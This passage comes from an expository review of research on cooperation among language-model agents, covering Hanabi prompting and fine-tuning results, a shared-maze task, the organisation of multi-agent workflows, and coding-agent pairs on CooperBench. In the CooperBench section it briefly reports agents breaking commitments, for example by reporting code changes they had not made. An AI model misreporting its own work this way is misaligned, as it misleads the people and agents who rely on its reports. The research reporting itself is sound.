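- **Mycroft** leaves the record-keeping to the players. Each one writes down its own deductions and gets them back on its next turn.

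Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally scored above 13 out of 25 even with Watson, while the other models scored below 10. The best models averaged about 15 to 18, depending on the prompt and the number of players. Experienced people score about 18 to 23, and Sudhakar and colleagues' generalist agent, which was trained specifically for Hanabi, scores at least 20 with two to four players. General knowledge therefore gave the best models much, but not all, of the score that players reach with practice at the game.

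### When written guidance helps

Sherlock raised the scores of most reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.9, while o4-mini gained only 0.6 on average and didn't benefit in teams of four or five. Among the other models, only Mistral Medium 3 improved. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points and Grok-3 lost 3.9. The same expert advice can evidently raise one model's score and lower another's, so a designer has to retest a prompt after changing the model.

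Sherlock differs from Watson in several ways, so Ramesh and colleagues also varied the prompt piece by piece. Grok-3-mini played one five-player deal ten times with each version. It averaged 14.5 points with an earlier benchmark's prompt, which lists what each card could be, and 15.4 when the researchers removed the list. It averaged 16.1 with Sherlock, which includes the list and instructions to calculate probabilities from it. The list may help only if the prompt also includes instructions for using it, but differences this small on a single deal could be due to chance.

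The models were weak at keeping track of the game. Sherlock does some of the tracking for them, as the game software did for Bard and colleagues' agents. When four of the best models had to keep their own notes with Mycroft, they scored lower than with Sherlock, by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and about 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Mixed teams and further training

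Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams, in which one Grok-3-mini player joined one to four o4-mini players. With Mycroft, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. In five-player games, the Grok-3-mini player raised the score by about 1.7 points, though it took only a fifth of the turns.

The SAD agents, by contrast, lost most of their points when paired with agents from other training runs. The language models probably avoided such a loss because they had learned from similar human texts, not by practising with copies of themselves until they developed a private code. However, the researchers tested only one pair of models, and in the larger teams most players still had copies of themselves as teammates.

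Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task, helped a small model much more than a better prompt helped the large ones. The small model was a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. Training it to imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21%. A second version learned by reinforcement learning from about 6,000 game situations in which a language model had rated the possible moves. With Sherlock, the second version's average score rose from about 4.8 points to 12.3, within about 3 points of o4-mini. With Mycroft, it rose from about 1.7 to 8.3.

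The second version also improved at a different cooperative game. Ten players each name a number without seeing the others' choices, and the sum has to match a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. In two sets of 200 games, teams of the original model won about 61%, and teams of the fine-tuned model won about 72%. Some of what it learned in Hanabi was therefore useful beyond that game's conventions.

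The best models in these tests, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores describe that generation and don't establish a limit on what language models can do. Ramesh and colleagues also cite open-source experiments from 2026 which suggest that small models can improve through reinforcement learning while playing with one another.

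### Good alone, worse together

In Hanabi, the rules limit what players can tell each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models without this limit, on a task that most of them could at least partly solve alone. Two agents had to find a route through a 6 by 6 maze. Each saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, but had to agree on every move.

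A separate model read each conversation and extracted the route. If a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still left to the goal when the valid part of the agents' route ends, the score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

If the shortest route has 8 steps and the agents end up 2 steps from the goal, they score 0.75. The score is negative if they finish farther from the goal than they started.

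Davidson and colleagues first gave each model the whole map, then both partial maps at once, and finally one partial map and a copy of itself as partner. They ran each version 100 times. About half the models were nearly perfect with the whole map, and about a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two maps. Almost all did significantly worse with a partner than alone, and small models trained to imitate larger ones often had the largest drops. The models working alone could review their answer once, which may explain a little of the difference.

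In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order. The agents were identical, but they had never practised together and had to agree on a convention during the conversation.

Which model speaks first can matter. o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In the examples Davidson and colleagues examined, o3 began by defining the coordinates and asking for the missing cells when it went first, but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it went second.

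A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker agents, although o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing o3 in later helped less. A designer could get some of the same benefit by writing the coordinate system into the prompt, but only if the designer controls both agents and knows in advance what they might misunderstand.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other model. In Hanabi, mixed pairs scored between the two models' results with their own copies, so that pattern does not always hold. The difference may arise because Hanabi's fixed list of moves leaves less room for misunderstanding.

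### When a team is worth having

If models lose so much when they work together, a designer should first check whether a team is better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four hand-written ways of organising a team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent, the orchestrator, assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined debate with an orchestrator. The researchers used nine models from three companies, kept the tools and prompts the same, and tried to match total computation. The table gives average success rates for three of the six kinds of task.

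| Task | One agent | Orchestrator | Debate | Separate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | about 55% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 17.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

Teams of agents, like Smith's contract net, did best when the subtasks were fairly independent. In financial analysis, for example, one agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations. Crafting a wall, by contrast, took a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, move the blocks and craft. A team that divided the recipe, inventory and crafting among different agents used up its budget on messages. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks.

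### Swapping the models

In a team of language models, replacing the model behind one agent causes teammate shift, because the other agents now have a new teammate even if every prompt and role stays the same. Replacing the model behind every agent also changes each agent's own ability, so a different score doesn't by itself show that the agents cooperate better or worse.

Kim and colleagues tried their written organisations on a web-search task with three newer models that had the same score on a general index of ability.

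| Model | One agent | Best team | Separate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 36% |

Teams helped both Gemini models much more than they helped GPT-5.2. Working separately hurt GPT-5.2 but not the Gemini models, although some of these differences amount to only a few questions. A formula fitted to the earlier results picked the best organisation in 87% of held-out cases. But for the three new models, it always picked debate with an orchestrator, which was never the best choice.

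They also mixed models within a team. Seven mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model. For example, a team with GPT-5 leading the much weaker GPT-5-nano got 19% of the answers right, compared with 34% when GPT-5 filled every role. Six mixed teams that debated as equals scored about 2 points above teams of the stronger model, so mixing unequal models worked better in debate than under an orchestrator. For one team of Anthropic models with an orchestrator, the paper gives two conflicting comparison scores, so it is unclear whether mixing helped there.

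### Organisation by experts and by algorithms

An algorithm can also design the organisation. Workflow search tries many prompts and arrangements, scores them on practice problems and keeps the best, much as Chocolate does with modules for robots. Another approach trains the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. *BayesFlow* describes a version called W4S, in which a small model learns to design workflows for stronger ones. Training W4S takes less compute because the strong models don't change.

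Using language models to supply domain knowledge is appealing because designing a team of agents by hand takes expertise. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes current practice as mostly trial and error guided by folk wisdom, such as the belief that adding agents always improves accuracy.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares six automatic methods with an expert-designed team. Some of the researchers had helped develop two of the six methods, so they had no obvious reason to want them to fail. Their baseline was a single model that answered each question five times and took a majority vote. This baseline matters because a team that makes many calls to a model may do better just because it gets more attempts.

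The main comparison uses 588 generated problems about share prices. Each problem gives 30 days of prices and several investors' trades, and the task is to identify which investor could reach a certain profit or loss first or last. In the expert design, one agent turns the question into a structured list. An ordinary program then starts two more agents for each investor, one to find the prices and one to do the calculations, and compares the results itself.

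| Model | One model, majority vote | Best automatic team | Expert-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | no significant gain | no gain |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 63.0% | 96.5% |

The expert design raised GPT-5 almost to a perfect score at about the same cost as the majority vote. The best automatic team for GPT-5 used MAS-Orchestra, an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning, and cost 1.9 times as much as the vote. It brought no significant gain with either of the other models. The expert design held up better when the model was changed, helping two of the three, but it couldn't make up for GPT-4o's mistakes in finding prices and calculating.

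This test was close to ideal for expert design, because the people who designed the team had also designed the problems and knew exactly how each one could be divided. The result shows how valuable that knowledge is, but it doesn't show that an expert would do as well on a task nobody fully understands.

The automatic methods had trouble finding such a division themselves. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 workflows found by the search method AFlow. Seven just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven did worse than the majority vote. MAS-Orchestra relied almost entirely on two of the four available kinds of agent, whatever the task. On the existing benchmarks, automatic teams clearly beat the majority vote only in very hard mathematics, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

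*Unified-MAS* also reports that hand-written teams designed for a particular task beat general automatic methods in nearly all settings. Giving the automatic methods program-generated components specific to each domain improves their results and lowers their costs. As with the robot swarms, useful building blocks seem to matter at least as much as whether a person or an algorithm puts them together.

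Some evidence also favours learned organisation. In *EvoMAS* (2026), an evolutionary algorithm varied the teams' configurations, including which model each agent used. With every underlying model tested, the evolved teams beat MetaGPT, a hand-written team that imitates a software company. On a benchmark of real software problems, they solved 63.8%, while the best single model solved 60.4%. MetaGPT is a ready-made design that was not written for these tasks, which may explain why it lost while the share-price experts won.

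A learned organisation can also work with a different model. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) observes that workflow searches repeatedly produce the same few arrangements for each kind of task. Its method therefore gives a language model examples of earlier workflows and has it write one for a new task without a search. The method was developed with GPT-4o-mini and also worked with Grok, Qwen and Gemma models. It kept more than 93% of its average performance when the researchers replaced the step names in the examples with random strings, so the arrangement of the steps mattered most.

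### Coding agents as partners

Programmers increasingly give work to coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs. Two agents may have to change the same code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 such tasks. Each agent added one feature in its own copy of the software and could message the other at any time. A program then merged the two copies and tested both features.

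Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. Messages made the agents less likely to change the same lines but didn't significantly increase their success. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts. In 42%, an agent had received its partner's plan but worked as though the partner weren't carrying it out. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, for example by reporting a change that it had not made. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a question unanswered. These agents can describe good teamwork, but they lack the reliable commitments that Tambe wrote into STEAM. Better prompts brought only small improvements.

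Organising the agents better helped more in two later studies. *Relic* (2026) adds a layer of organisation around two equal partners. On 47 of the CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary pairs succeeded in 13, a single agent in 26 and pairs using Relic in 28. Relic thus removed the penalty for working together, but its pairs did only slightly better than a single agent, and the comparison covers only one model.

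*When Parallelism Pays Off* divides a project among agents according to which parts of the code depend on each other. On one benchmark, this raised the average share of tests passed from 56.8% for a single agent to 68.1% and cut the time by 45%. Simply giving each agent different files reached only 57.7% and cost more, because the agents wrote parts that didn't fit together and had to redo them.

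Both approaches require someone to organise the whole team. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents working for separate people who may not know about each other. In its 85 contradictory tasks, the obvious solutions to the two requests clash, though a joint solution exists. For example, the two requests might each add a different option at the same position in a command. In the other 70 tasks, called complementary, the two pieces of code have to work together. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and averages for three open-weight models, each tested with two coding programs.

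| Who does the work | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |

The loss persisted when the researchers swapped the models. Agents unaware of each other are unlikely to coordinate, but telling them about each other didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right parts of the code, but they read messages too late or didn't follow the design they had agreed on.

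Agents that took turns, each starting from the code the other had finished, succeeded in around half of the cases. A single agent given both requests still succeeded more often. Like a social law, taking turns works without either agent predicting what the other will do. But it is slower than working in parallel, and in a project with 100 agents, each might have to wait for 99 others.
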